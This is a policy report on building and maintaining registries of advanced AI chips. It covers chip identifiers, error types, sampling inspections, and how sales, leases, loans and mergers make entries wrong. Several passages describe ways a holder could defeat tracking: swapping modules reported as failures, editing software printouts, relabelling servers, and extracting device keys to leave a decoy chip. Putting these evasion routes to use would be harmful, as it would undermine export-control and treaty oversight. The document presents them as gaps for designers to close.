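# How registries of AI chips lose accuracy and how to keep them correct

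## What an AI chip registry is and what makes it accurate

An AI chip registry is a record of which advanced AI chips exist, who owns and holds them, and where they are. It is a proposed tool of compute governance, which means overseeing AI development by monitoring or controlling the computing hardware it needs. It would work roughly like a vehicle register. An authority would open an entry for each chip, and the people responsible for the chip would report what happens to it. An entry that was correct when written can be false a year later, because companies sell, lease, move, repair and scrap chips, and smugglers carry some of them across borders.

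AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for high-end data-centre chips, and registry proposals keep to roughly that scope. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives Google's TPUs, Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI250 as examples. Gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 fall outside this scope because they exchange data with other chips more slowly, which makes them less suitable for large training runs.

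Governments have several reasons to want to know who has these chips. Chips are physical objects, so they can't be copied and shared as easily as data, algorithms and finished models. Sastry and colleagues point out that large-scale training often takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it detectable. Suppliers can withhold hardware, officials can measure computing power, and very few companies can make the chips. A list of who holds how many chips therefore shows roughly who could train the largest models. It would also help an export-control agency check that chips it allowed into one country have stayed there, and help the parties to an AI treaty check each other's declarations.

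### What one entry contains

Proposals differ on what an entry should contain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists serial numbers, ownership history, declared purpose, transfers and the location of use. Other proposals add reports of damage or loss, which implies a field for the chip's condition. The invented example below shows one possible entry that covers all of this and records when someone last checked it.

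| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number 1652-0417 |
| Model | Nvidia H100 |
| Owner | A leasing company in Ireland |
| Holder | A data-centre operator in Johor, Malaysia |
| User | A software firm in Brazil |
| Location | The operator's site in Johor |
| Status | In service |
| Last verified | 12 March 2026 |

The owner has legal title to the chip, the holder has physical possession of it, and the user is whoever's work runs on it. One company can be all three, but often isn't. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI development takes place on rented chips, which customers use remotely through cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Owners may not hold their chips either. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the owner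 responsible for arranging an inspection with whichever firm has physical access.

If a registry had only an "owner" field, an inspector relying on it would go to an office in Ireland that contains no chips, and a regulator would learn nothing from it about the Brazilian firm. The user field is the hardest of the three to keep accurate, because a cloud provider can give the same chip to a different customer every hour. A registry could reasonably record only long leases and leave shorter ones to the provider's billing records.

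In this report, a chip registry covers the hardware and the people responsible for it. Some papers use the word "registry" differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes data centres that keep a registry of chip activities, which is a log of the work the chips have done.

### How the proposal developed

In March 2023, Shavit proposed a "chip-owner directory" as one part of a system for verifying rules on AI training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a company's or country's chips for traces of forbidden training runs, which requires a list of chips to sample from. The list would begin at the fabs, the factories that make chips. At the time, fewer than two dozen fabs worldwide could produce chips at the 14-nanometre scale or finer, the range used for efficient AI chips. Each party in the supply chain would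 be responsible for the chips it held until they reached their final owner, whose name would be recorded in the directory beside each chip's identifier. The directory would need updating whenever a chip was resold or damaged, and the random inspections would also test the directory's accuracy. If an owner reported losing a large number of chips at once, the inspecting body could investigate whether the owner was lying.

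Seven months later, Fist and Grunewald's CNAS paper recommended a pilot registry with a narrower purpose, to record where exported chips were supposed to be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, had no reliable way of knowing this. BIS would collect the data by attaching a reporting duty to export licences that it would normally grant, and owners would report when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip. A small version that borrowed inspectors from existing export checks could cost less than $1 million.

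In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues described an international registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a chip to a ledger. Auditors could use the ledger to detect diversion (the deliberate transfer of a chip to a place or user that the law or its licence does not allow) and to decide who was liable for it. Their paper was more cautious about the idea than the earlier ones. It was an open question how to attach a unique identifier to each chip cheaply and without damaging it, and they wanted governments to first work out which privacy interests a registry might infringe and how an oppressive government might misuse it.

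Papers on treaty verification then made the registry part of larger schemes. Scher and Thiergart proposed locating the chips once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the fabs, and then continuing to monitor the chips. They preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because secret sites may be hard to find, the chip supply chain is narrow, and advances in distributed training may let many separate sites work together as one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would begin with unique identifiers and a registry and later add safeguards built into the hardware.

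The most demanding scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China locate existing chips and track new ones. The coalition would check owners' reports against supply-chain records, intelligence, power consumption, inspections and whistleblower testimony. By contrast, the approach in 2023 relied mainly on owners' reports, tested by sampling.

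### What exists in late 2026

No comprehensive registry of AI chips appears to be in operation as of early December 2026. The United States came closest with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of their large clusters. Those reports covered clusters rather than individual chips, and a January 2025 order revoked the requirement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that EU, US and UK rules all relied on computing figures that companies reported about themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. International proposals remained at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

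Only partial measures exist. A US rule of November 2026 requires licences for some sales of AI chips to data centres abroad, but a licence records permission for a sale and does not by itself track the chip afterwards (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Nvidia now requires "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Congressional leaders had approved including the Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at diversion, in the annual defence legislation, but it was not yet law in early December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*).

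Governments of importing countries can know even less. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the US government for a list of the companies that buy Nvidia's chips so that officials could create registry records and watch for re-export. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

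Estimates of smuggling reflect the same lack of records. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. With a working registry, analysts could start from a list of missing chips and rely much less on models.

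### Completeness, correctness and currency

An accurate registry is complete, correct and current, and a registry can have any one of these properties without the others. It is complete if every chip within its scope has an entry, correct if every field in each entry is true, and current if someone has confirmed each entry recently.

A registry can have some of these qualities and lack others. If the Johor chip has not moved since 12 March, its entry is still correct in December, but it is nearly nine months old and a regulator cannot tell it from an entry that became wrong in April. If the operator sold the chip in June and falsely confirmed in December that it was still in Johor, the entry is current but wrong. Even if all the operator's entries were correct and current, the registry would be incomplete if the warehouse next door held 500 unregistered chips.

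Completeness depends on what the registry is supposed to cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) starts from a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation of an agreement becomes possible. The agreement must then specify which types of chip the parties have to track. Exemptions narrow the scope further. CNAS suggested exempting small purchases, for example of eight chips or fewer, as long as they remained a small part of the market.

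Older chips are a bigger problem. Shavit observed in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to locate them. A registry that adds chips only as they leave the factory would therefore lack these chips from the start.

Errors in a registry fall into four classes:

- A ghost entry describes a chip that no longer exists or is no longer where the registry says it is held. The Johor operator scraps the chip without telling anyone, or a smuggler ships it abroad.
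- An unregistered chip is a working chip that has no entry.
- A duplicate is a second entry for the same chip, which can arise when the leasing company and the data-centre operator each register it.
- A wrong field is a false statement about a chip that does exist and is in its recorded place. The Brazilian firm's contract ended in May, say, or a clerk typed H200 for H100.

Sastry and colleagues also use "ghost chips" to mean chips that a factory makes in secret and nobody traces. Those would be unregistered chips, whereas a ghost entry is a record with no corresponding chip.

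Some of these errors are much harder for inspectors to find than others. If inspectors pick entries at random and ask to see the chips, they will find ghost entries and many wrong fields about as often as these occur. They will never find unregistered chips this way, because those chips have no entries to pick, so a registry can pass every test of its entries and still be badly incomplete. Shavit therefore also wanted a count of all the chips that fabs produce and inspections of data centres discovered by other means.

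### How much error each use can bear

An official who wants to know a country's total computing power can live with a good deal of error. Let N be the number of AI chips in the country, U the number of those without an entry, G the number of ghost entries and D the number of surplus duplicates. The number of entries, E, is then

E = N − U + G + D

and the total is right whenever U equals G + D, however large all three are. Suppose a national registry has 1,000,000 entries, of which 40,000 are ghosts and 10,000 are duplicates, while 50,000 chips in the country have no entry. One entry in twenty is false and one chip in twenty is absent from the list, yet the total is exactly right.

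The errors cancel less completely when the official converts the number of chips into computing power, because some chip models are more powerful than others. Suppose that half the entries are for an older chip and half are for a newer one with three times the computing power. If all the false entries are for older chips and all the unregistered chips are newer ones, the registry understates the country's computing power by just under 5 per cent, which is a small error for a national estimate. Wrong names in the owner and user fields don't affect the estimate.

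BIS might also use the same registry to find out whether smugglers have taken 10,000 of the million chips. CNAS designed its inspection programme for this goal, using 10,000 as the number of chips in a large training cluster, and calculated that a few hundred random inspections a year would be enough. Errors don't cancel out here, because an unregistered chip in one warehouse doesn't make up for a registered chip that has left another.

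Innocent errors make smuggling harder to detect. Suppose 10,000 of the 40,000 ghost entries belong to smuggled chips and the other 30,000 to chips that their holders scrapped without a report. In 1,000 random inspections, BIS would expect to find about 40 chips missing. With no smuggling it would expect about 30, and chance alone commonly shifts that number by five or six. The count would not be enough to show whether chips had been smuggled, so BIS would have to investigate each missing chip. The small samples in the CNAS plan are therefore practical only if few chips go missing for innocent reasons, or if holders can quickly prove what became of them. Entries must also have been verified recently, because CNAS wanted 90 per cent confidence about any six-month period. An entry last verified nine months ago would serve for a national estimate but is too old for detecting smuggling.

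A registry can also be used to verify a treaty, and the accuracy it needs then depends on the task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules from showing that there are no undeclared uses. The first task requires correct holder and user fields for known clusters, and a missing entry elsewhere does little harm. The second requires the registry to be complete, which sampling its entries cannot test.

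The fewer chips a violator needs, the more complete the registry must be. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that a check on inference, the running of finished models, would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually all the relevant clusters, because inference takes relatively few chips. Scher and colleagues would ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Seventeen unregistered H100s in one room would break that rule, but they would be only 0.0017 per cent of a stock of a million chips, far below the 1 per cent that CNAS set out to detect. Seventeen chips could not train a leading model, so the practical danger begins at some higher number. Scher and Thiergart worry about groups of perhaps 5,000 chips that train a model together from separate sites. Each group would still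 be only half a per cent of a million-chip stock.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that export enforcement is a good place to test the methods that a later AI treaty would need. That seems right for methods such as site inspections and location checks. The argument is less convincing for testing whether a registry is complete, because an export registry covers only exported chips. It could work well for years without listing any chips installed in the United States or made by China for its own use, and a treaty between the two countries would have to count both.

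## How a chip is identified over its lifetime

The first field of a registry entry is the chip's identifier, and every later check depends on it. An inspector who finds an H100 in Johor must be able to tell whether it is the one in the entry or another of the same model. An accelerator contains several parts with their own numbers, and technicians separate some of these parts during repairs. The registry therefore has to specify which part it tracks and which number identifies that part.

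### From die to rack

A fab makes chips on round silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into dies, the small rectangles that contain the circuits. A packaging plant then joins the die to stacks of memory in a single package. The package goes onto a small circuit board with a heat sink to form a module, which is what people usually mean by "an H100". A baseboard connects several modules, commonly eight. A server contains the baseboard and ordinary processors, and a rack holds the servers. The table shows how inspectors can identify Nvidia hardware at each level.

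| Level | Identifier | Who assigns it | How an inspector reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Electronic chip ID | The fab | Through test pins on the circuit board |
| Package | Markings on its surface | The chip company or its packager | By eye, once the heat sink is off |
| Module | Serial number, and a UUID that exists only in software | Nvidia | Label, bar code or software |
| Baseboard | Its own serial and part numbers | Nvidia | Through the server's management controller |
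| Server | Chassis serial number | The server maker | Label or management controller |
| Rack | Chassis serial number, in systems sold as whole racks | The system maker | Software on the rack's GPUs and switches |

Administrators can already see much of this chain with nvidia-smi, Nvidia's program for inspecting the GPUs in a machine. Lenovo's *GPU problems*, a troubleshooting page for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, reproduces a printout from March 2026 that gives one GPU's serial number, the serial number of its chassis (here the whole rack), and the GPU's position (slot 26, tray 16, module 1). According to Nvidia's manual, the rack's switches can also report a chassis number and position, so an inspector can compare the switches' reports with the GPUs'. But the printout is an ordinary text file, and an operator could edit it before sending it.

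A chip's position in a server is not a reliable identifier. On the server in Lenovo's *Install an H100 GPU*, the module in physical socket 3 appears as slot 22 in the management controller and as number 0 in nvidia-smi. Nvidia warns in the nvidia-smi manual that the number nvidia-smi assigns can change when the machine restarts, and that several GPUs on one board may share a serial number. The UUID is unique to each GPU but doesn't appear on any label, so a registry would do best to record both the UUID and the serial number.

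### Chip IDs, serial numbers and keys

The electronic chip ID, or ECID, is a number that the fab writes into the die. According to Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the fab does this while testing the wafer, by blowing tiny fuses that nobody can restore. The number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read it without opening the package, by connecting an adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board. Suitable tools cost less than $250 when the 2013 standard for ECIDs came out, according to IEEE-USA InSight. Interrupting the server's work is probably a bigger drawback than the price of the tools, since the pins are inside a working server.

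An attacker can corrupt an ECID by blowing more fuses. Changing it to a number he chooses is much harder, because he would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. The fab doesn't have to alter a finished chip, because it assigns the identifier in the first place. University of Florida's *Hardware Metering* (2018) notes that a factory assigning stored identifiers can give several chips the same one or leave it out.

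The serial number is the easiest identifier to read. Every Nvidia GPU has it on a visible label with a bar code, according to Nvidia's guide to finding the number (2023). Software can also read it, through nvidia-smi or the management controller, a small separate computer for administering the server. Some servers have no management controller, and some controllers can't list GPU serial numbers. Anyone with a printer can copy a label, and smugglers can relabel whole servers the same way. Comparing the label with the number software reports catches a swapped sticker, unless someone has also falsified the software's output.

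A cryptographic key gives better evidence. Nvidia engineers writing in Communications of the ACM explain that every H100 has its own pair of keys, one private and one public, and a certificate for the public key. The private key is in the chip's fuses from production, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, and Nvidia issues the certificate. These make attestation possible, in which a chip proves its identity or state with a signed statement. It works as follows:

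1. The verifier, a program run by whoever is checking the chip, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip returns a signed report that includes this number and measurements of its firmware and settings.
3. The verifier checks the signature, traces the certificate back to Nvidia and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked it.
4. The verifier also checks that the random number matches, because otherwise someone could have recorded an old report and sent it again.

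Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a unique device identifier, the hardware model and the certificate's status among the contents of the result. The result has no field for the owner or location. To use it, a registry would have to store the device identifier beside the serial number when it creates the entry, so that an inspector can match the signed report to the label.

Nvidia introduced the on-chip hardware that this process relies on with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so a registry can't use the same check for the older A100. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) also points out that Nvidia did not design the system to resist advanced physical attacks. An attacker with the chip in a laboratory might extract its key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope, then move the chip and leave a decoy to answer in its place. The paper doesn't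 demonstrate such an extraction, and extracting keys from thousands of chips would take much more work than extracting one.

### Hardware fingerprints

Fingerprinting identifies a chip without a stored secret. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and software can measure some of the differences. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) identified computers by small variations in speed between the execution units of their GPUs. The method in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) is less specific. It relies on rounding differences that are the same for every GPU of one model, so it could detect someone swapping an H100 for an older model but not for another H100.

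Tee and Happel, in a paper for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, tried to tell individual data-centre GPUs apart. Their program makes the processing units of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the value it found, which shows when it got its turn, and the order differs from one GPU to another. The program repeats the race many times and joins the results into a list of numbers that serves as the GPU's fingerprint.

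A fixed fingerprint would be easy to fake, because the holder could save it and send it again after moving the chip. The program therefore takes a seed, a number that changes which threads race and how long each waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. A server would later send one unused seed at a time and compare the answer with the record. The server could also use the delay before the answer arrives to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

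The program was tested on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. It ran ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and two as the test. The registered fingerprint closest to each test fingerprint came from the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 97.3 to 99.5. Using two test runs and keeping the better match identified the right GPU every time, with an interval of 98.5 to 100.

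These are good results for a first test, but a registry would need far lower error rates. If a national registry checked a million chips and the 98.8 per cent rate held, about 12,000 legitimate chips would fail, more than the 10,000 smuggled chips that the CNAS inspection plan was meant to detect. Even the perfect score is consistent with an error rate of 1.5 per cent. The error rate might also rise with scale, since it is harder to pick one GPU out of a million than out of 24. A registry could avoid that search by checking each chip only against its own entry, but runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a good deal, so some legitimate chips would still fail.

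Registration would also take time. Checking a chip weekly for five years requires 260 unused seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, the manufacturer would have to run the program for about 100 minutes on every chip before selling it. Chips already in use would have to be registered the same way at their holders' sites, with someone present who could confirm each chip's identity.

Tee and Happel say researchers still need to establish whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and temperature changes, and throughout a chip's life. Researchers also need to find out whether an attacker could run the fingerprinting program faster than expected, or simulate a chip well enough to pass a check without having it. Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker who had defeated the known ones could still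 fail the next check.

The table compares the four identifiers.

| Identifier | Ease of reading | Resistance to copying | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECID | Needs access to test pins | High, except against the fab | Stays with the die |
| Printed serial number | Seconds, by eye or scanner | Low | Stays with the board, even if the chip moves to another one |
| Device key | Remote, on Hopper and later | High, but uncertain if an attacker has the chip in a laboratory | Stays with the die |
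| Fingerprint | Remote, about three seconds a run | Unknown | Should stay with the die, but no long-term test exists |

The serial number and the device key would be the most practical pair of identifiers for a registry starting today. A clerk can record the serial number without special equipment, and an inspector who doubts it can check the device key.

### Why the registry should list modules

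A registry of servers would be cheaper to run than a registry of modules because it would have roughly an eighth as many entries, but it would not show when a module had been replaced. Dell instructs technicians replacing a failed H100 to undo four screws, lift the module and its heat sink off the baseboard as one part, and put a new one in the socket. The server keeps its chassis number, baseboard and place in the rack. Its registry entry still correctly lists one server with eight H100s, although one of them is now a different chip.

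The removed module may be repairable, or may never have been broken. Suppose an operator with 1,000 of these servers replaces 200 modules in a year. The server registry lists 8,000 chips before and after, and an inspector would find 8,000, but nobody has a record of where the 200 removed modules went. The operator could sell working chips to a smuggler and replace them by reporting them to the manufacturer as failures, or by buying others elsewhere, without making any entry in the server registry false.

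The solution is to give every module its own entry and link that entry to the equipment that contains the module. Database designers call this a parent-and-child record. The baseboard is the parent of its modules, the server of the baseboard, and the rack of the server. Each link has a start date and an end date. Suppose the Johor chip from the earlier example, number 1652-0417, fails in September 2026 and the operator replaces it.

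| Item | Parent | Position | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack R-14 | Johor site | Row 3 | 4 Feb 2025 | |
| Server SV-5510 | Rack R-14 | Slot 6 | 4 Feb 2025 | |
| Baseboard B-2207 | Server SV-5510 | | 4 Feb 2025 | |
| Module 1652-0417 | Baseboard B-2207 | Socket 3 | 4 Feb 2025 | 9 Sep 2026 |
| Module 1652-0417 | Repair depot, Penang | Shelf | 9 Sep 2026 | |
| Module 1652-0981 | Baseboard B-2207 | Socket 3 | 9 Sep 2026 | |

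Two rules let the registry's software catch many mistakes without an inspection. A module can have only one current parent, and a socket can have only one current module. If the operator reports the new module but forgets the old one, socket 3 would have two modules, so the software rejects the report. If he reports that 1652-0417 has left the baseboard, he also has to give its next parent, so the chip can't drop off the list. The rules don't help if the operator reports nothing. Someone then has to read the serial numbers inside the server and compare them with the record.

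The links also save work. When the operator moves the rack to another site, he changes one line to update the recorded location of every chip in the rack. A mistake in that line would give all 72 chips in a rack like the GB300 NVL72 the wrong location.

The same problem can also occur inside the module if a workshop takes a working chip off a damaged board and puts it on another. The serial number stays with the old board, while the ECID and the device key go with the chip. Whoever assembles the module should therefore record which chip is in it, and a workshop that moves a chip should have to report which board it is now on.

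### A commitment to the production record

So far, the registry depends on someone having entered every chip. To protect the evidence of which chips exist, Cankaya suggests that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, publish a cryptographic commitment to its record of chip IDs. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the record but would expose any later change to it.

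The string would come from a Merkle tree, which uses a hash function. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same string. To build a tree for four chips, TSMC would hash each chip's ID to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It would then hash these in pairs, and hash the two results together:

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

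TSMC would publish only the root, and a new one whenever it added a batch of chips. If anyone later changed or deleted one ID, the record would produce a different root.

The tree also lets TSMC prove that one chip is in the record without disclosing the rest. To prove this for the third chip, TSMC gives an inspector the chip's ID, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The inspector calculates the root from these and compares it with the published one. In a record of a million chips, each proof needs only 20 hashes. Chip IDs follow a pattern, so someone who received h₄ could hash likely IDs until one matched. To prevent this, TSMC should add a secret random number to each ID before hashing it.

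Cankaya worries most that an employee working for smugglers could alter the production database. He notes that Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing process secrets. The case suggests that insiders can get at sensitive systems, though it involved theft rather than altered records. Publishing the root costs almost nothing, and Cankaya wants TSMC to do it before a dispute gives anyone a reason to doubt the record.

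Cankaya infers from the age of the ECID standard, and from a fab's need to trace faults, that TSMC has a complete record. He states this as fact in his title but writes "in all likelihood" in the text. He also claims that all modern processors have such identifiers, whereas SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* calls the practice "far from universal", though established in complex chips such as processors. The inference is plausible for AI chips, but only TSMC can confirm it.

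The commitment would prove only that nobody had changed the record since publication. If TSMC had left out a secret batch from the start, the root would still match the false record. Cankaya acknowledges this possibility but thinks it contrived, because someone would have had to plan the secret production before governments had much reason to want it. The commitment would also cover only TSMC's chips, so Chinese fabs would have to make their own commitments.

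The record would list dies rather than finished accelerators, and the two counts differ because some dies fail testing and each of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs contains two. Inspectors comparing production totals with a registry would need to see the record itself, since the root doesn't show how many dies the record lists. They would also need packaging records to work out how many accelerators the dies became.

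The commitment also would not show where any chip went. If inspectors found an H100 in a smuggler's warehouse, TSMC could prove that it had made the die, and perhaps on which wafer, but not who had bought the module or when it had left its registered site. Cankaya calls this the harder question and points to a 2019 design by Zhang and Guin in which each company in the supply chain signs the chip's ID when it hands the chip on. If every company signed, the signatures would show who last accepted responsibility for the chip.

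## Sales, leases, moves and changes of ownership

A registry entry can become wrong without anyone breaking the law. A cloud company might buy a rack through a distributor, borrow against it, put it in another firm's building, rent it to a customer and sell it three years later. Each event changes at least one fact that the registry records, and the registry's operator learns of it only if somebody files a report.

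No government appears to require reports of all these events. The closest to a general duty is the US licensing rule mentioned earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. One part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must then file monthly reports. Another part covers data centres worldwide that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The table shows roughly what the rule requires for each event.

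| Event | Fields that change | Who knows first | What the US rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale through a distributor or reseller | Owner, holder, usually location | The seller at each step | A licence or monthly report for the five countries |
| Resale of used servers | Owner, holder, usually location and user | Seller, buyer and any broker | The same as for new chips |
| Lease of chips | Holder and user, often location | Lessor and lessee | The same, if the lease sends chips to one of the five countries |
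| Sale and leaseback | Owner | The two companies and their lawyers | No specific report |
| Move between sites | Location, sometimes holder | The site operator | A licence for some moves across borders |
| Merger or takeover | Owner, or only the owner's parent | The merging companies | A licence in some cases where the new parent is Chinese |
| Insolvency | Whoever controls the chips, later the owner | The court's administrator | No specific report |
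| Seizure by a lender | Holder or owner, often user | The lender | No specific report |
| New cloud customer | User | The cloud provider | A licence for large amounts of computing power supplied to Chinese companies |

### New and used sales

A chip can be sold several times before anyone switches it on. The chip company sells it to a server maker, which sells the server to a distributor, which sells it to a cloud company. Each seller knows its own buyer but may not know the next one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Those reports would cover much of the production and four very large buyers, but would miss a sale by a distributor in Singapore to a small cloud company, or that company's sale of its old servers.

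The monthly reports under the new US rule cover some of these sales. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product name and stock code, the computing power, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers. If a company imports ten identical 72-chip racks in January and sells one in June, BIS could know that 72 chips had left but not which 72 registry entries to change. Requiring serial numbers in the reports would let BIS identify the right entries.

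Recording a sale too early also causes errors. Licensing records that a congressional committee chairman released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of them had shipped as of May. A registry that changed its entries on approval would have wrongly listed all of these chips as being in China. The holder and location fields should therefore change on delivery, whatever the date of the licence or contract.

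There is much less public information about used accelerators. There seems to be no reliable count of how many were resold in 2025 or 2026, and even prices are uncertain. McNulty (2026) argues in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* that a cluster's value depends on how its operators set it up, how well it is running and whether the people who know its quirks still work there. Chuang and Liu report in *Banks chase risky chip loans* that bankers in Asia also worry about how to value chips over the longer term. Lenders could use prices from a busy open market, so their doubts suggest that large clusters are rarely sold, or are sold privately. Either way, a registry's designers have no good estimate of how many resales to expect each year.

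### Loans, leases and seizures

Far more is public about borrowing. In March 2026 the US neocloud CoreWeave announced a loan of up to $8.5 billion. According to Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026), the borrower and owner of the GPUs is CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII LLC. This is a special-purpose company, set up to hold particular assets and debts separately from the rest of the group. The lenders rely on a contract under which Meta pays for the computing capacity. A registry entry that listed "CoreWeave" as the owner of these chips would be wrong, though the mistake would do little harm until CoreWeave or its subsidiary ran into trouble.

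Other companies have borrowed in similar ways. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Lambda, another cloud company, closed a $1.008 billion loan for GPU servers on 1 October 2026. Chuang and Liu report that banks played key roles in recent GPU loans of about $3.8 billion to three companies in Asia, including $3.1 billion to Zankore in Indonesia.

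The total for chip-backed loans is harder to find. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* cites Morgan Stanley data showing $466 billion of AI-related debt issued in 2026 up to September, compared with $101 billion in the same period of 2025. That figure also covers data centres and other AI borrowing, so it can't be used to work out how many chips are pledged. The size of a single loan can't be used for this either, because companies like CoreWeave draw the money in stages as they build.

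A lease separates the owner from the holder for longer. Oracle is reportedly considering an arrangement in which investors fund a separate entity to buy chips and lease them to Oracle. The registry would list that entity as the owner and Oracle as the holder from the first day. The risk to the registry comes mainly when the lease ends. The owner may then sell the chips to a company that Oracle has never dealt with, and Oracle, as the recorded holder, may know only that someone collected them.

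In a sale and leaseback, a company sells its chips to a financier and immediately rents them back. The chips stay in the same racks, with the same staff and customers. An inspector who checked every serial number against the registry would find nothing wrong, even though the registry listed the wrong owner for every chip. Only the contract shows the change, so the companies that sign it should have to report the sale.

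If a borrower stops paying, many registry entries can change at once. McNulty writes that in June 2025 xAI signed a $5 billion debt facility that lets its lenders take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs outside Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money. The registry would then have to record a new user, and perhaps a new holder, for 200,000 chips that had not moved. McNulty doubts that the lenders would want to run a cluster. They might instead sell it in lots, which would give the chips many new owners and locations.

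Insolvency creates a similar problem, with fewer people left to solve it. A court's administrator takes control, the engineers who knew where each rack was find other jobs, and nobody left may know the password to the registry account. The administrator has to list the assets anyway, so a registry could require a copy that includes serial numbers. This may be the last good opportunity to correct the entries before a sale scatters the chips.

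Registries would benefit from recording the lender when a company pledges its chips as collateral, as many vehicle registers do for cars bought on credit. Registry staff would then know whom to ask if the borrower disappeared. Lenders also have their own reasons to know where their collateral is. The law firm Katten already advises them to check export-control risks before lending and to write the relevant promises into loan contracts (*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A lender could also have the borrower promise to report every move of the chips to the registry.

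### Mergers and moves

A buyer that acquires a data-centre company's chips becomes their new owner, but if it buys the company's shares instead, the company still owns the chips under the same name and only its parent changes. The registry's owner field is then still correct but no longer shows who controls the chips. This matters under the US rule, which depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A registry should therefore record the ultimate parent of each owner and user, stored once per company so that a single correction after a takeover updates the records of all the company's chips.

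Moving a rack between two sites of one company changes only its location. The site operator knows first, and a distant owner may never hear of it. Two recent measures outside the registry could reveal some moves. Nvidia is requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are, as described earlier. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An import declaration records the chips' arrival in the country but not a later move from Johor to Kuala Lumpur, though a sudden drop in one site's power use might prompt someone to ask about it.

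### One rack, five changes

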